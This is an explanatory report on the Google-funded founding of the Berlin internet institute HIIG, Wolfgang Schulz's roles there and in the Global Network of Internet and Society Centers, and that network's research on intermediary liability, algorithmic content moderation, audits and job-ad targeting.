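# Wolfgang Schulz and the founding of HIIG and the Network of Internet and Society Centers

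## How was HIIG founded, what was Schulz's part, and did Google's money compromise it?

Wolfgang Schulz is a German media lawyer and one of the four founding directors of the Alexander von Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society (HIIG), a research institute in Berlin that studies how digital technology changes politics, law, business and public debate. HIIG opened in October 2011 with money from Google. Three Berlin institutions founded it: the Humboldt University, the University of the Arts and the WZB, a social science research centre. The Hans-Bredow-Institut (HBI), a media research institute in Hamburg now called the Leibniz Institute for Media Research, joined them as a partner and sent Schulz. HIIG was also an early member of the academic Global Network of Internet and Society Research Centers (NoC). Google remained HIIG's main institutional funder until 2023, and critics have asked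 for years what the company got in return.

Schulz already had a career in media law when HIIG was founded. According to his HIIG staff profile, *Wolfgang Schulz, Prof. Dr*, he studied law and journalism in Hamburg, has taught in the university's law faculty since 1997 and joined HBI's board of directors in July 2001. He completed his Habilitation, the German qualification for a professorship, in 2009, and became professor of media law and public law at Hamburg in November 2011, a few weeks after HIIG opened. From 2010 to 2013 he also sat on the Bundestag's commission on internet and digital society, advising the German parliament on internet policy while the institute took shape. Much of his research concerns online intermediaries, services such as search engines and social networks that carry or sort other people's content, so his subject overlapped with the business of HIIG's donor, Google,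 from the institute's first day.

### From a speech to a registered company

Before the institute existed, Google's chairman, Eric Schmidt, told an audience at the Humboldt University on 16 February 2011 that the company wanted to fund a centre for debate about the internet and society, "literally to the tune of millions of euros". The quotation appears in *Google's Academic Influence in Europe*, a hostile 2018 report by Campaign for Accountability, a Washington watchdog group.

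By July the partners were in place. The Humboldt University invited the press to a presentation of the planned institute, and Google's German policy office announced the line-up. *Research Institute for Internet and Society in Berlin* (Senges, 2011) named four directors and their fields. Ingolf Pernice of the Humboldt University would cover the internet and constitutional law, Jeanette Hofmann of the WZB internet governance and policy, and Thomas Schildhauer of the University of the Arts internet-based innovation and the economy. Schulz would cover media governance, roughly the study of how laws, regulators and companies' own rules govern the media.

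Senges wrote that the four institutions had agreed "to join with us in founding the Institute", which would make Google a founder too. According to HIIG's own history, German research had no place where several disciplines could study the internet together, the partners set out to fill that gap, and an unrestricted gift from Google helped make this possible. Both accounts can be true, but the known dates fit Google's better, because Schmidt spoke in February and the partners declared their intention only in the summer. The academics may well have been in talks before he spoke, though.

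The opening took place on 25 October 2011 in Humboldt University's main auditorium, before 500 guests by Google's count, and a three-day academic symposium followed. David Drummond, a senior vice president of Google, gave one of the speeches. State secretary Birgit Grundmann spoke in place of the federal justice minister, Sabine Leutheusser-Schnarrenberger, who missed the event because of negotiations before a euro summit.

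At that point HIIG had directors and had held its opening party, but it did not legally exist until 28 March 2012, when it entered the commercial register as a non-profit limited company. Sources therefore date its founding to either 2011, when it opened, or 2012, when it was registered. HIIG itself uses both years. Its latest annual report gives 2011 (HIIG, 2025), while its *Financing* page gives 2012. HIIG's *5 Years of Exploring Digital Spheres and Society* misprints the date of the inauguration as October 2012.

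HIIG's founding shareholders were the three Berlin institutions. HBI was never one of them, but has a cooperation contract, first signed on 1 July 2012. Schulz therefore joined as the delegate of a partner institute, with one of four directorships and one of four research fields. Neither Google nor HIIG, in its account of the founding, gives him a larger part than the other three directors or credits him with the idea or with bringing in the money. Schulz, Hofmann and Schildhauer, three of the original four, were still research directors in 2024.

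### Who holds the money and who sets the research

HIIG has consistently responded to worries about Google by pointing to its structure. In early 2012, Hofmann explained that the original structure had two companies, one to finance the work and the other, the institute, to decide its contents and aims. The financing company was GFI (in English, the Society for the Promotion of Internet Research), a non-profit. HIIG called GFI its own funding company in 2013, but by 2019 it was calling GFI a subsidiary of Google.

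Since January 2015, HIIG has had a parent foundation, the Stiftung Internet und Gesellschaft, whose main task is to support it financially. The institute's research directors draw up the research agenda, and an international advisory board reviews it. Niva Elkin-Koren of Tel Aviv University has chaired the board since 2012.

Schulz and Schildhauer are the only two members of the foundation's executive board, and both are also research directors of the institute. According to HIIG's transparency report for 2024, the foundation post is unpaid, and the research directors receive an expense allowance of €2,000 a month. A seven-member supervisory council appoints the executive board, according to Stiftung Internet und Gesellschaft's *Committees* page. Three seats belong to the founding institutions, three to outsiders, and one to GFI. In 2024, Sabine Frank, Google's director of government affairs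 and public policy for the German-speaking countries, held GFI's seat.

The foundation that funds HIIG is legally separate from it, but some of the same people serve in both. Some of the arrangement supports independence, since academics, not the donor, run the foundation, the council's members take no instructions, and HIIG publishes the whole structure. But Schulz can't use the common defence that researchers need not know or care where the money comes from. He shares responsibility for the foundation's budget, is appointed to that post by a council that includes Google's policy director, and helps choose what the institute studies. Any protection for his research from the donor must therefore come from other sources, such as his tenure at Hamburg, the advisory board or his own judgement.

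### How much Google paid

Institutional funding pays for an institute as a whole, while third-party funding is money that researchers win for particular projects, for example from ministries, research councils or the EU.

Google's funding was institutional. In the press release *Institut für Internet und Gesellschaft sichert langfristige Finanzierung* (2013), HIIG reported €4.5 million from Google for 2011 to 2013 and another €4.5 million for 2014 to 2016. The contract also included an option through 2019, worth €2.25 million outright plus up to €2.25 million to supplement money HIIG raised elsewhere. Campaign for Accountability's figure of at least €9 million committed through 2019 matches the total of the two firm instalments. In May 2019, GFI gave another €4.5 million, partly for a new laboratory on AI and society. In HIIG's *Internet research in Germany supported by 4.5 Million* (2019),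 Hofmann called this the concluding grant.

*How Google quietly funds Europe's leading tech policy institutes*, a 2021 investigation by Clarke, Williams and Swindels for the British magazine *New Statesman*, put Google's total funding of HIIG to that point at almost €14 million. *How Big Tech Charms and Bullies European Politicians, Journalists and Academics*, which Kayser-Bril wrote for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch at around the same time, put it at €13.8 million.

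These numbers don't quite add up. The two firm instalments and the 2019 donation total €13.5 million, which is already close to the reported total without the option. If Google had also paid the full option, the sum would have been €18 million. Perhaps most of the option lapsed, or perhaps part of the 2019 donation had not yet arrived when the journalists counted.

The percentages are easier to misread than the sums because they don't all measure the same thing. Six years after the founding, Google still provided close to three-quarters of HIIG's total funding, according to a figure that Campaign for Accountability got from HIIG. For 2019, HIIG expected other funders and project grants to cover about 50% of its budget, which would leave about half for Google. Clarke and colleagues reported that Google provided a third of HIIG's third-party funding, which doesn't mean that its share of total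 funding had dropped to 33%. Their figure is odd because HIIG normally counts unrestricted gifts like Google's separately from third-party money. The journalists may have been using the term loosely.

### The case against HIIG

Campaign for Accountability first points to the timing of Google's funding. In 2010 Google admitted that its Street View cars had collected private data from Wi-Fi networks, in breach of German privacy law. Germany's cartel office was looking into complaints about the company from newspaper publishers and a Microsoft subsidiary, and the justice minister, Leutheusser-Schnarrenberger, had said publicly that she saw a giant monopoly developing. A year later Google paid for an internet law institute in Berlin and invited the minister to open it. Schmidt had said openly that he hoped the centre would be good for the web and for German understanding, and that it would "make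 Google stronger".

Senges, who announced the institute, worked in Google's German policy office. He wrote on LinkedIn that he led the company's work to plan and launch HIIG and manage the relationship with it. Another Google manager, Wieland Holfelder, sat on the foundation's supervisory council in 2018. Three HIIG researchers had previously worked for Google, two of them in policy or legal posts.

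Another concern is access to policymakers. According to Campaign for Accountability, HIIG had held more than 160 events and produced more than 240 papers and reports, many on subjects in which Google had a financial interest, such as copyright, data protection and the "right to be forgotten", which lets people ask search engines to remove links about them. In September 2012 Google contributed €30,000 to a conference on the internet and human rights held with the German foreign ministry. More than 100 officials and academics attended, and one of the ministry's organisers was a former Google lobbyist. The foreign minister, Guido Westerwelle, spoke there in favour of self-regulation over state regulation, a preference Google shared.

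HIIG could most easily have avoided the charge about disclosure. The group found that few of the institute's scholars mentioned Google's support in their papers. Shoshana Zuboff, a Harvard professor and well-known critic of Google, had a related complaint after HIIG invited her to speak in November 2019. According to Kayser-Bril, she said she found out only at the last minute that Google was one of the donors, and she called such subsidies part of an effort "to keep us confused".

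The evidence makes a decent case that Google wanted influence and had arranged things so that it might get some, but a much weaker case that this biased HIIG's research. Campaign for Accountability conceded that not all of the institute's papers favour Google's preferred policies and that many of the scholars are respected and use sound methods. Its evidence about the research consists largely of topics and event titles, but an institute for internet and society would normally study copyright and privacy, whoever funded it.

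In *Oracle Is Funding a New Anti-Google Group* (Roberts, 2016), the software company Oracle, then in a long lawsuit against Google, confirmed that it was one of many contributors to the group's Google project. Although the group was attacking others for opacity, its deputy director declined to name the other contributors. *My 'Not a Shadowy Nonprofit Group' T-Shirt Has People Asking Questions*, a later post on the blog Pixel Envy, used tax filings to trace almost all of the $1.2 million that the group received in 2019. About half came from one of Warren Buffett's foundations and most of the remainder from the New Venture Fund, a charity that passes on other donors' money. The post found no sign of impropriety. It is unknown whether Oracle was still contributing when the European report came out in 2018.

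Most of the facts about HIIG come from HIIG and Google themselves, so none of this makes them wrong, but it is a reason to be careful with the group's inferences. For example, after complaints about its earlier American database of Google-funded academics, the group removed the papers of a scholar it had listed only because she was affiliated with a Google-funded centre at Stanford. Tech Transparency Project's *Google Academics Inc. Update* records that the centre had never paid her.

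### The replies

Hofmann gave her best-known answer, "Of course we will not allow ourselves to be bought", to the Goethe-Institut in February 2012, though it appears in the 2018 report as if it were a response. In the 2013 press release, Schildhauer promised strict separation between research and its financing and cited the advisory board's regular reviews. The firmest commitments are in HIIG's fundraising rules. Donors may not influence research or appointments, HIIG publishes all results, and donors have no claim to use them. These rules are part of every funding agreement, so a donor who broke them would be in breach of contract.

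Google said at the opening that HIIG was "not a 'Google Institute'" and promised not to interfere. In *Responding to the "Campaign for Accountability" report on academic research*, its reply to the group's American report of 2017, Google added that it requires grantees to disclose its support and that they often publish work it disagrees with. The disclosure requirement is hard to reconcile with the finding about HIIG's papers. If Google had such a rule, either it did not cover researchers whose salaries came from a general institutional gift, or nobody enforced it. In 2021 a Google spokesperson repeated to the *New Statesman* that the company has rigorous measures to ensure independence.

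Schulz does not seem to have published his own response to the 2018 charges. His only known statement about the institute's funding is from 2025 and is about its new donors.

All these replies rule out a donor telling researchers what to write, but the more thoughtful critics were not alleging that. Researchers at institutes with money from big technology companies told Clarke and colleagues that they felt no outward pressure. One, who stayed anonymous, thought the influence was subtler: the companies look for academics who already lean their way, preferably with political connections, and then support them. Tommaso Valletti, formerly the European Commission's chief competition economist, said that influence is not only a matter of distorted results but also of "the kind of questions you ask yourself". A rule against interference does not prevent either kind of influence. Schulz certainly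 had political connections, but somebody would still have to show that he leaned Google's way.

### What would show bias

Crude interference by Google would leave traces, such as a cancelled project, a suppressed paper or a researcher who left in anger. Kayser-Bril cites the New America Foundation, an American think tank with Google funding, which in 2017 dismissed a team that had criticised the company's monopoly power. Google denied any part in the dismissal. Neither Kayser-Bril nor the other critics report anything comparable at HIIG.

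Slanted conclusions would take more work to detect. One could collect HIIG's papers on a topic such as the right to be forgotten, add papers on the same topic from institutes without Google money, remove the names, and have readers grade how much each paper favours Google. Campaign for Accountability did not attempt this, though it had about 240 publications to start from.

A scholar can agree with a donor without being influenced by the donor's money. In 2017 Schulz argued that Germany's new Network Enforcement Act, which obliged large social networks to delete unlawful posts quickly, endangered freedom of communication. The argument suited Google because the law applied to YouTube, but civil-liberties groups were also making it, and a constitutional lawyer could reach the same conclusion independently. A better test than agreement would be to compare Schulz's positions before and after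 2011, which is feasible because he had been on HBI's board for ten years by then.

Valletti's point about research questions is the hardest to test. Someone would have to count how much of HIIG's work dealt with Google's market power, advertising business or ranking of search results, and compare that with the work of similar institutes. Even then, a difference might only reflect whom HIIG had hired, and each side could explain it in its own favour. Until someone makes the comparison, the sensible position is that Google's money gave HIIG a conflict of interest, that HIIG's rules reduced it, and that no one has shown an effect on the institute's findings.

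### New funders in 2025

Google's institutional funding ended in 2023, after eleven years by HIIG's count. On 15 October 2025 HIIG (2025) announced €4 million in institutional funding from three German non-profit foundations, the Joachim Herz Stiftung, the Stiftung Mercator and the Stiftung Wissenschaft und Demokratie. The institute also raises about €3 million a year in third-party funding. Schulz thanked the foundations for stability and for "the freedom to address new issues" (HIIG's English version).

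HIIG described the new grant as the basis for realigning its research themes, which now include democratic change, the future of law, and entrepreneurship, alongside its existing work on AI and society. Valletti's worry about who shapes the questions applies to charitable foundations too, although these three, unlike Google, don't run search engines. Critics can now compare what HIIG's researchers published on Google's money with what they publish without it. The separation from Google is not quite complete, because Frank still appears on the foundation's list of council members.

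## How did the Network of Centers begin, and what did Schulz do in it?

HIIG helped launch the NoC, a loose association of academic centres that study the internet and its effects, at a symposium at Harvard from 6 to 8 December 2012. HIIG had opened a little over a year earlier, and it coordinated the network for the first two years. The main accounts of the launch don't mention Schulz. He appears later as co-author of a 2015 comparison of laws on online intermediaries, as HIIG's spokesman when a European branch started in 2017, and as a member of the committee that runs the network.

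### The Harvard symposium

The Berkman Center for Internet & Society at Harvard, now called the Berkman Klein Center, convened the meeting with seven co-hosts: HIIG, the Centre for Internet and Society in Bangalore, the technology centre of the Getulio Vargas law school in Brazil, Keio University in Japan, the Nexa Center in Turin, and MIT's Media Lab and Center for Civic Media. Participants came from 22 countries. Two American charities, the MacArthur and Ford foundations, paid for the event.

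Urs Gasser, then the Berkman Center's executive director, led the Network of Centers, according to Harvard University's *HLS symposium marks launch of global network of interdisciplinary centers*. Many of the participants had already worked together informally for years. Much of what they wanted from a network was mundane, such as a map of who was researching what, mailing lists, staff exchanges and a large yearly meeting.

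They also discussed intermediary liability, a subject close to Schulz's own. According to the Bangalore Centre for Internet & Society, they talked about how governments were making intermediaries liable for what users post, which in effect turned private companies into judges. Joris van Hoboken of the University of Amsterdam suggested a project on the topic, which the network took up in one of its first studies.

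The final report, the Berkman Center's *A Symposium on Internet-Driven Developments*, credits many of the proposals to named people, including two HIIG directors. Schildhauer suggested a database of existing research projects, and Pernice wanted a better answer to global privacy problems than protectionism. The report does not name Schulz. He may still have attended, since it has no list of participants and covers only a sample of the proposals, but the report offers no basis for calling him a founder of the network.

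HIIG's own notice, *Towards a Global Network of Internet and Society Centers*, doesn't mention Schulz either. It lists Mayte Peters, manager of the network, as the institute's contact. HIIG had agreed to work with the Berkman team on the next round of talks, and Peters presumably did much of the daily work that followed.

### Rules and limits

Participants at Harvard broadly agreed that even a decentralised network needed some leadership, and several suggested that the co-hosts continue to provide it. The guiding principles, printed in the Network of Centers' *Roadmap 2017-18*, more or less followed that suggestion. A committee of directors from the founding centres, now called the Executive Committee, steers the network by "rough consensus", an internet engineering term for general agreement without a formal vote.

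A secretariat that rotates among the centres handles the network's administration. HIIG held it from 2012 to 2014, the Nexa Center from 2014 to 2016, and the Institute for Technology and Society of Rio de Janeiro (ITS Rio) for 2017 and 2018. The Nexa Center records €80,000 in funding for its network activities up to 2016, a small sum compared with Google's grants to HIIG.

Each centre keeps sole control of its research agenda and follows its own rules on fundraising and conflicts of interest. The network takes no formal positions on policy, so neither HIIG as secretariat nor Schulz as a committee member could commit the other centres to a view. The network can find a researcher who knows Turkish or Korean law, get people in eight places to work on the same questions, and help new centres get started.

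In practice, the line on policy is less clear. The 2017-18 roadmap suggested that members could respond quickly to a pending bill by explaining, from their own countries' experience, why it might do harm. It also proposed a study that could provide evidence of the "negative outcomes" of internet blocking. That proposal stated the expected result before anyone did the study, though most researchers in the field probably dislike internet blocking, with good reason. The rule does leave responsibility for any particular claim with the people who sign it.

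### The 2015 study of online intermediaries

The network published its first joint study in January 2015. HIIG's *Multistakeholder as Governance Groups* (2015) describes twelve case studies of bodies that bring together governments, companies, academics and others to make or advise on policy. The network concluded that no single model suits all such bodies. HIIG quoted Schulz in its announcement of the study. HIIG's case study was about the Bundestag's commission on internet and digital society. Schulz had sat on that commission, but HIIG did not mention this in the announcement.

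Schulz's clearest intellectual contribution to the network came a few weeks later with *Governance of Online Intermediaries* (Gasser and Schulz, 2015), which compared the rules for online intermediaries in the United States, the European Union, Brazil, Turkey, India, South Korea, Thailand and Vietnam. Other researchers wrote the eight case studies. Gasser and Schulz wrote the synthesis, but there is no public breakdown of which of them wrote which part. The Berkman Center coordinated the project with seed money from the MacArthur Foundation.

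The project first had to define "intermediary", because the laws did not agree on what one is. India's law even included telephone carriers. Gasser and Schulz settled on services that stand between content and users, matter to public communication, and are not traditional journalistic media. The researchers writing the case studies started from a shared set of broad questions and discussed their work in meetings and online calls. Gasser and Schulz then compared the results for patterns in how each system defined intermediaries, when it held them liable, who enforced the rules, and how operators could be expected to react.

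The most useful finding was that most of the laws set out when a platform is liable for other people's posts, rather than ordering it to do anything in particular. The platform then adjusts its behaviour to avoid liability. Gasser and Schulz call this contextual regulation, and its results depend on the incentives it creates.

The United States and South Korea show the difference. Suppose a patient posts an angry but truthful account of a clinic, and the clinic demands its removal. In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects the platform, as long as it didn't write the post, whether it removes the post, leaves it up, or removes it and later restores it. Gasser and Schulz call this a symmetric incentive because the threat of liability gives the platform no reason to favor removing the post or keeping it.

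Under a South Korean legal clause on "temporary action", a platform that received a complaint could avoid liability by removing the post, but ran a risk by leaving it up. A single post is worth very little to a platform, so even a small chance of a lawsuit makes removal the sensible choice, whether or not the post is lawful. Gasser and Schulz doubted that Korean lawmakers had intended this. They found the same imbalance in India and Thailand.

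Platforms in the United States also have a reason to remove material when they receive a copyright complaint, because those complaints fall under a different law, the Digital Millennium Copyright Act. South Korea has a government agency, the Korean Communication Standards Commission, with an important role outside copyright, so any difference in removals between the two countries could have several causes. The argument gives a reason to expect a Korean platform to remove too much, but it doesn't show how large the problem was, and the synthesis has no figures for how much lawful material platforms removed in either country.

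Courts can also create such incentives by accident. In 2014 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in the Google Spain case that people could ask a search engine to remove certain links from the results of searches for their names. Gasser and Schulz pointed out that the ruling gave Google a new power, even though it looked like a defeat for the company. Google makes the initial decision on each request, and it had to write the rules for balancing privacy against access to information because the court supplied few criteria. By the end of October 2014 Google had more than 160,000 requests to handle. The person asking for removal cares a great deal about the outcome, but the owner of the page may never hear about the request, and nobody represents the people who might have wanted to read the page.

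Gasser and Schulz also sorted government action by function. American law mostly enables intermediaries to grow by shielding them from liability. Notice-and-takedown systems, under which an operator removes material after a complaint, are meant to balance the interests of different parties. Vietnam's licences and Thailand's rules protecting the honour of the king mainly constrain what intermediaries can do.

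Their claim that democracies rely on courts, while countries with a weaker rule of law rely on agencies, is less convincing. South Korea is a democracy with a strong agency, and eight cases are too few to generalise much from. Relying on courts can also produce inconsistent rulings. Before Brazil passed its internet law, the Marco Civil, Brazilian judges had taken three incompatible approaches to providers' liability for users' posts: no liability, liability because the business itself creates risk, and liability only where the provider was at fault.

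The paper ends with advice to lawmakers. They should understand how intermediaries work and make money, and consider human rights as well as economic benefits. They should also look at the whole range of regulatory tools, account for hidden drawbacks such as the extra power that takedown duties give large companies, and learn from other countries. This advice is hard to disagree with, which makes it less useful to someone drafting a law.

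The synthesis is, by its own account, a selective and mostly descriptive reading of the case studies that does not lead directly to "best practices". The case studies also differ in scope. The European one examines a single ruling in depth, the Turkish one centers on a dispute involving eBay, and the Brazilian one follows a series of court decisions. Two systems may therefore look different partly because the case studies cover different things. The synthesis gives no rule for choosing the eight case studies, and it describes the law as of early 2015.

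The paper discusses Google at length, but its notes on authors and funding don't mention that Google was then HIIG's main institutional funder. Campaign for Accountability later complained about this kind of omission. The paper's arguments don't consistently favour Google. The warning that regulation could harm innovation suited the company, but the suggestion that powerful operators might have to respect their users' freedom of speech did not.

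### AI and the European Hub

The 2017-18 roadmap, written for ITS Rio's term as coordinator, put the ethics and governance of AI first among six possible research topics, ahead of hate speech, encryption and blockchain. It included an invitation for members to join a project that the Berkman Klein Center and the MIT Media Lab were already leading, so the initial push seems to have come more from Massachusetts than from Berlin. The network devoted its official meeting in November 2017 to AI and inclusion.

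HIIG lists a talk Schulz gave on the ethics and governance of AI at ITS Rio in July 2017. That October, HIIG and HBI held an invitation-only workshop on algorithmic decisions and human rights, with examples ranging from software in job agencies to the digital arms race.

The European Hub followed about a week later. At a meeting in Berlin, representatives of 15 institutes, including Nexa and centres in Amsterdam and Paris, agreed to cooperate more closely on research and events. They modelled the hub on the Digital Asia Hub, a think tank founded in Hong Kong in 2015. HIIG agreed to lead the new hub for two years, with AI as its first common research topic. In HIIG's *European Hub for Internet and Society Research launched* (2017), Schulz said that the hub would strengthen European internet research and help European theories contribute more to the understanding of digital society. The statement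 shows that he spoke publicly for HIIG on the project, but it is weak evidence that he organised it.

The hub's ambitious plans included a common European research agenda and ethical standards for internet research. According to HIIG's *Global network for internet research*, the European network later grew to 58 institutions. The page mostly lists talks, workshops and summer schools. It also lists one large research project, which began in August 2020 and was about the ethics of digitalisation.

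### The network since 2024

By Nexa's count, the network grew from just over 30 institutions in January 2015 to 76 in November 2016. Nexa later reported that its work with the network had slowed after the Covid pandemic. By 2024 the Digital Hub Association, based in Switzerland, was coordinating the network, according to the Datasphere Initiative, a data-governance group that joined the network that year. Armando Guio is the network's executive director.

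The Network of Centers' *Roadmap 2024-2026* (2025) lists generative AI first among its research topics. It also calls for more work with policymakers, and reports that several governments in Latin America and Africa have asked member centres to assess their AI policies and draft laws. The secretariat wants to use the centres' research to give feedback on new bills, which would be difficult without taking positions, even if the network avoids calling them formal.

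Schulz now sits on the network's Executive Committee, though HIIG's profile of him doesn't give a start date. The best evidence of his part in running the network is Network of Centers' *The World at a Digital Crossroads* (2024), the agenda for its annual meeting in Bangkok in October 2024. It lists him as moderator of a discussion on safeguarding democracy and as a speaker on global cooperation. He and Sandra Cortesi of the University of Zurich were also to present the next version of the network's governance model in a members-only session. The model was a collective product, based on earlier consultations and the committee's deliberations, but presenting it is a more substantial role than any on record for him in 2012.

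In March 2026 Guio announced five new members in *Welcoming New Centers to the Global Network of Internet and Society Centers* (Guio, 2026). They are at Gadjah Mada University in Indonesia, Kyoto University in Japan, Stellenbosch University in South Africa, and George Washington University and New York University in the United States. Guio gave no new total. Adding five to Nexa's 76 would not give the current number, because other centres have joined since 2016 and some may have left.

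## What did the Ethics of Digitalisation project do, and what did it recommend on AI?

In August 2020 the NoC began The Ethics of Digitalisation, a two-year project in which groups of mostly early-career researchers worked for a few weeks at a time and wrote practical advice on questions such as how platforms should use AI to remove posts. Germany's federal president, Frank-Walter Steinmeier, was its patron and opened it at his official residence, Schloss Bellevue. Stiftung Mercator, one of the three foundations that later agreed to fund HIIG after Google, gave around one million euros, according to HBI's *Global Dialogue on the Ethics of Digitalisation*. HIIG coordinated the project, with the Berkman Klein Center, the Digital Asia Hub and HBI as the main partners.

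From August 2020 to October 2021, the network's centres held four research sprints, most lasting eight to ten weeks, and four clinics, lasting between four days and a month. They also held one discussion with people from politics, public administration and civil society. According to the final report, *The Ethics of Digitalisation* (Global Network of Internet and Society Research Centers, 2022), the project had 151 fellows from 51 countries. About half came from law or the social sciences, and 13.5% from computing.

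Steinmeier hoped that the fellows would help find minimum ethical standards that very different countries could share. When he received the results in February 2022, he raised the question, asked by some critics, of why Germany was organising global debates on ethics instead of improving its own capacity for digital innovation. He conceded that German and European companies often trailed in the data economy and that the German state was still digitalising its own services. But he argued that ethics and innovation were not alternatives, because healthy competition needs basic standards first and countries could race to the bottom without them.

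The first part of that reply fits poorly with the history of the internet, since the American platforms grew huge under very light rules, though Steinmeier might say that this was not healthy competition. A simpler answer to the critics is that a million euros over two years would not have funded much innovation.

Steinmeier credited Schulz with coordinating the project together with colleagues at the other institutes. The final report lists Schulz first among its ten research leads, and he signed its preface with Sandra Cortesi of the Berkman Klein Center and Malavika Jayaram of the Digital Asia Hub. The report lists three other people under project coordination, so they presumably did most of the daily organising. According to HIIG's *When scholars sprint, bad algorithms are on the run* (2020), five other HIIG researchers led the first sprint, and Schulz gave opening remarks at its closing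 event. The fellows produced the findings on content moderation and job advertising, but Schulz co-wrote the report of a later clinic on explaining automated decisions.

### Software that removes posts

The first sprint dealt with algorithmic content moderation, the use of software to find, rank, restrict or remove users' posts. Thirteen fellows in nine countries worked on it online for ten weeks, from August to October 2020. They had outside mentors and met representatives of Facebook and Google. They then split into three groups, each of which wrote a policy brief.

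Platforms receive too many posts for people to check, so they use two main kinds of software to help. Matching software computes a digital fingerprint of an image or video and compares it with a database of known material, such as child abuse images, so it can only recognise material already in the database. Classification software looks for patterns, such as certain keywords or shapes that suggest nudity. It can catch new material, but it can only estimate what the material means.

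When the pandemic kept many of YouTube's human moderators out of the office in the spring of 2020, the company relied more on software. In *Freedom of Expression in the Digital Public Sphere*, Cowls, Darius and colleagues compared YouTube's transparency reports for the first two quarters of that year. YouTube removed 6.1 million videos in the first quarter and 11.4 million in the second. Users appealed against just under 3% of removals in both quarters, but the share of appeals that led YouTube to restore the video rose from 24.7% to 49.4%. That works out at roughly 41,000 restored videos in the first quarter and 160,000 in the second. The fellows inferred that the software performed worse than human moderators, and a YouTube representative confirmed this to them.

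Iramina, Spencer-Smith and Yan (2020), another group in the same sprint, warn in *Disclosure Rules for Algorithmic Content Moderation* that figures on appeals and reinstatements are a poor guide to accuracy, because many users never appeal against a wrongful removal. The 160,000 restored videos were 1.4% of all removals that quarter, and the figures don't show how many of the others were mistakes. YouTube may also have set its software to remove videos on weaker evidence while the moderators were away. If so, some of the extra mistakes came from the company's decision, and better software would not necessarily have prevented them.

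Cowls and colleagues describe three weaknesses of moderation software: it misses context, works less well in languages with little training data, and handles memes and GIFs poorly. This was a fair account of the classifiers of 2020, which mostly processed one post at a time. Meta, Facebook's owner, has since begun to moderate with large language models, which can use much more context. The fellows' proposals have dated less than their technical claims, since the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation decisions, still warns of bias and invented facts and asks for regular audits in *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*.

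### Disclosure, appeals and audits

Iramina and colleagues propose giving users, researchers and the public different kinds of information, an idea they adapted from Paddy Leerssen's work on recommendation systems. A user whose post is removed would learn whether software had made the decision without human review. Researchers would get access to the moderation tools and to an archive of deleted posts, with exceptions for material such as child abuse images. The public would get standardized reports showing how many posts software had flagged or deleted in each country under each rule, with an estimate of the software's accuracy.

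In October 2020, platforms published much less than this. Twitter's content moderation reports had nothing on automation. Facebook gave a "proactive rate", the share of removed posts that it had found before any user reported them, but did not make clear how many of those it had found automatically. Iramina and colleagues also compared nine recent national laws and bills, including Germany's Network Enforcement Act, and found that none explicitly required platforms to disclose how they use AI in moderation.

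A standard format is probably the most useful part of the proposal, because outsiders can't compare platforms that each choose their own measures. But an accuracy rate depends on someone's judgment of which removals were correct. The fellows propose that a public authority settle such definitions, with advice from platforms, researchers, users and civil society groups.

Cowls and colleagues propose what should happen after a platform removes a post. Suppose a woman posts a racist insult she received, in order to condemn it, and the platform's software deletes the post as hate speech. The platform would have to notify her, and if she complained, a trained human reviewer would have to hear her side and give a reasoned decision by a deadline. If she lost, she could go to an ombudsperson, a public authority that could order the platform to restore the post and, where necessary, pay her compensation.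 Either side could then appeal to a court.

Every platform that hosts posts from the public would have to offer this complaints procedure. Platforms with a large influence on public debate would also have to report regularly on complaints and publish a yearly assessment of how their moderation software affects freedom of expression. The ombudsperson would check these documents and could impose penalties on platforms that ignored its recommendations.

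The problem with the ombudsperson proposal is the number of cases. According to the figures above, YouTube left about 164,000 appealed videos offline in the second quarter of 2020. If the uploaders of 1% of those videos had gone to the ombudsperson, one platform would have produced about 1,600 cases in three months, each needing a legal judgement about freedom of expression. The fellows acknowledge that complaints procedures could be a burden for smaller platforms, but they don't propose a way to screen out weak cases before they reach the ombudsperson.

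Regulators who only read a platform's disclosures have to trust that they are accurate, so *Making Audits Meaningful* (Bloch-Wehba, Fernandez and Morar, 2020) recommends that the law require algorithmic audits. These are outside examinations of how an automated system behaves and what risks it creates. Auditors would need the code, the data, and information about how staff designed the system and what they assumed.

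They cite Facebook as a cautionary example. In 2012 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered the company to submit to independent audits of how it oversaw the security practices of outside app developers. The auditor, PricewaterhouseCoopers, referred in its report only to policies Facebook had already made public.

Bloch-Wehba and colleagues set four conditions to prevent this: independence, access, publicity and resources. Neither the company nor the government should be able to control the audit. The company should not be the only one to decide what auditors see, though a tiered system could protect trade secrets. The public should be able to find and understand the results. Platforms should pay, perhaps through a fee based on their size, but an independent body should handle the money so that auditors don't depend on the companies they examine.

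The fellows leave open whether a state authority, a self-regulatory body or a mixed institution should run the system. This is a large gap, because a self-regulatory body could easily end up close to the industry. They recognise that audits might become box-ticking, and that repressive governments might use them to control what people say online.

The condition about money is also relevant to HIIG, whose main institutional funder in 2020 was still Google. All three briefs call for binding duties that YouTube would have had to meet, so there is no obvious sign that Google softened them. But the briefs are weak evidence about HIIG's own research, because the fellows worked at other institutions.

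### How a neutral job ad can reach fewer women

In February 2021, twelve fellows spent two weeks at HIIG's clinic on job advertising, which shows how an automated system can treat people unequally without anyone intending it. Their report, *Increasing Fairness in Targeted Advertising* (Eren, Hondrich et al., 2021), divides the advertising process into three stages: the advertiser picks an audience, the platform delivers the ad, and the user sees it.

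Bias can enter at the first stage even if the advertiser never mentions gender. Postcodes and languages can stand in for legally protected characteristics. Platforms also let advertisers upload a list of people and ask for an audience that resembles them. If an engineering firm uploads a list of its current staff and most are men, the similar audience may be mostly men too.

At the second stage, the platform holds an automatic auction each time somebody opens a page. Advertisers bid to show that person an ad, so people whom many advertisers want to reach cost more. Suppose an employer bids 2.5 cents per person to show an ad for a programming job to 1,000 men and 1,000 women. Other advertisers, such as sellers of cosmetics and clothes, outbid the employer for 600 of the women but only 300 of the men. The job ad then reaches 700 men and 400 women, so women make up 36% of the people who see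 it, even though the employer bid the same amount for everyone and the other advertisers weren't trying to affect who saw the job ad.

Something similar seems to happen on real platforms. The clinic's report describes a 2018 experiment in which Anja Lambrecht and Catherine Tucker ran job ads on Facebook. Facebook showed the ads mostly to men, although women who saw them were more likely to engage. That higher engagement probably makes women more expensive to reach. In their later article *Algorithm-Based Advertising* (2021), Lambrecht and Tucker concluded that the advertising algorithms were not biased as such and that economic forces produced the uneven result.

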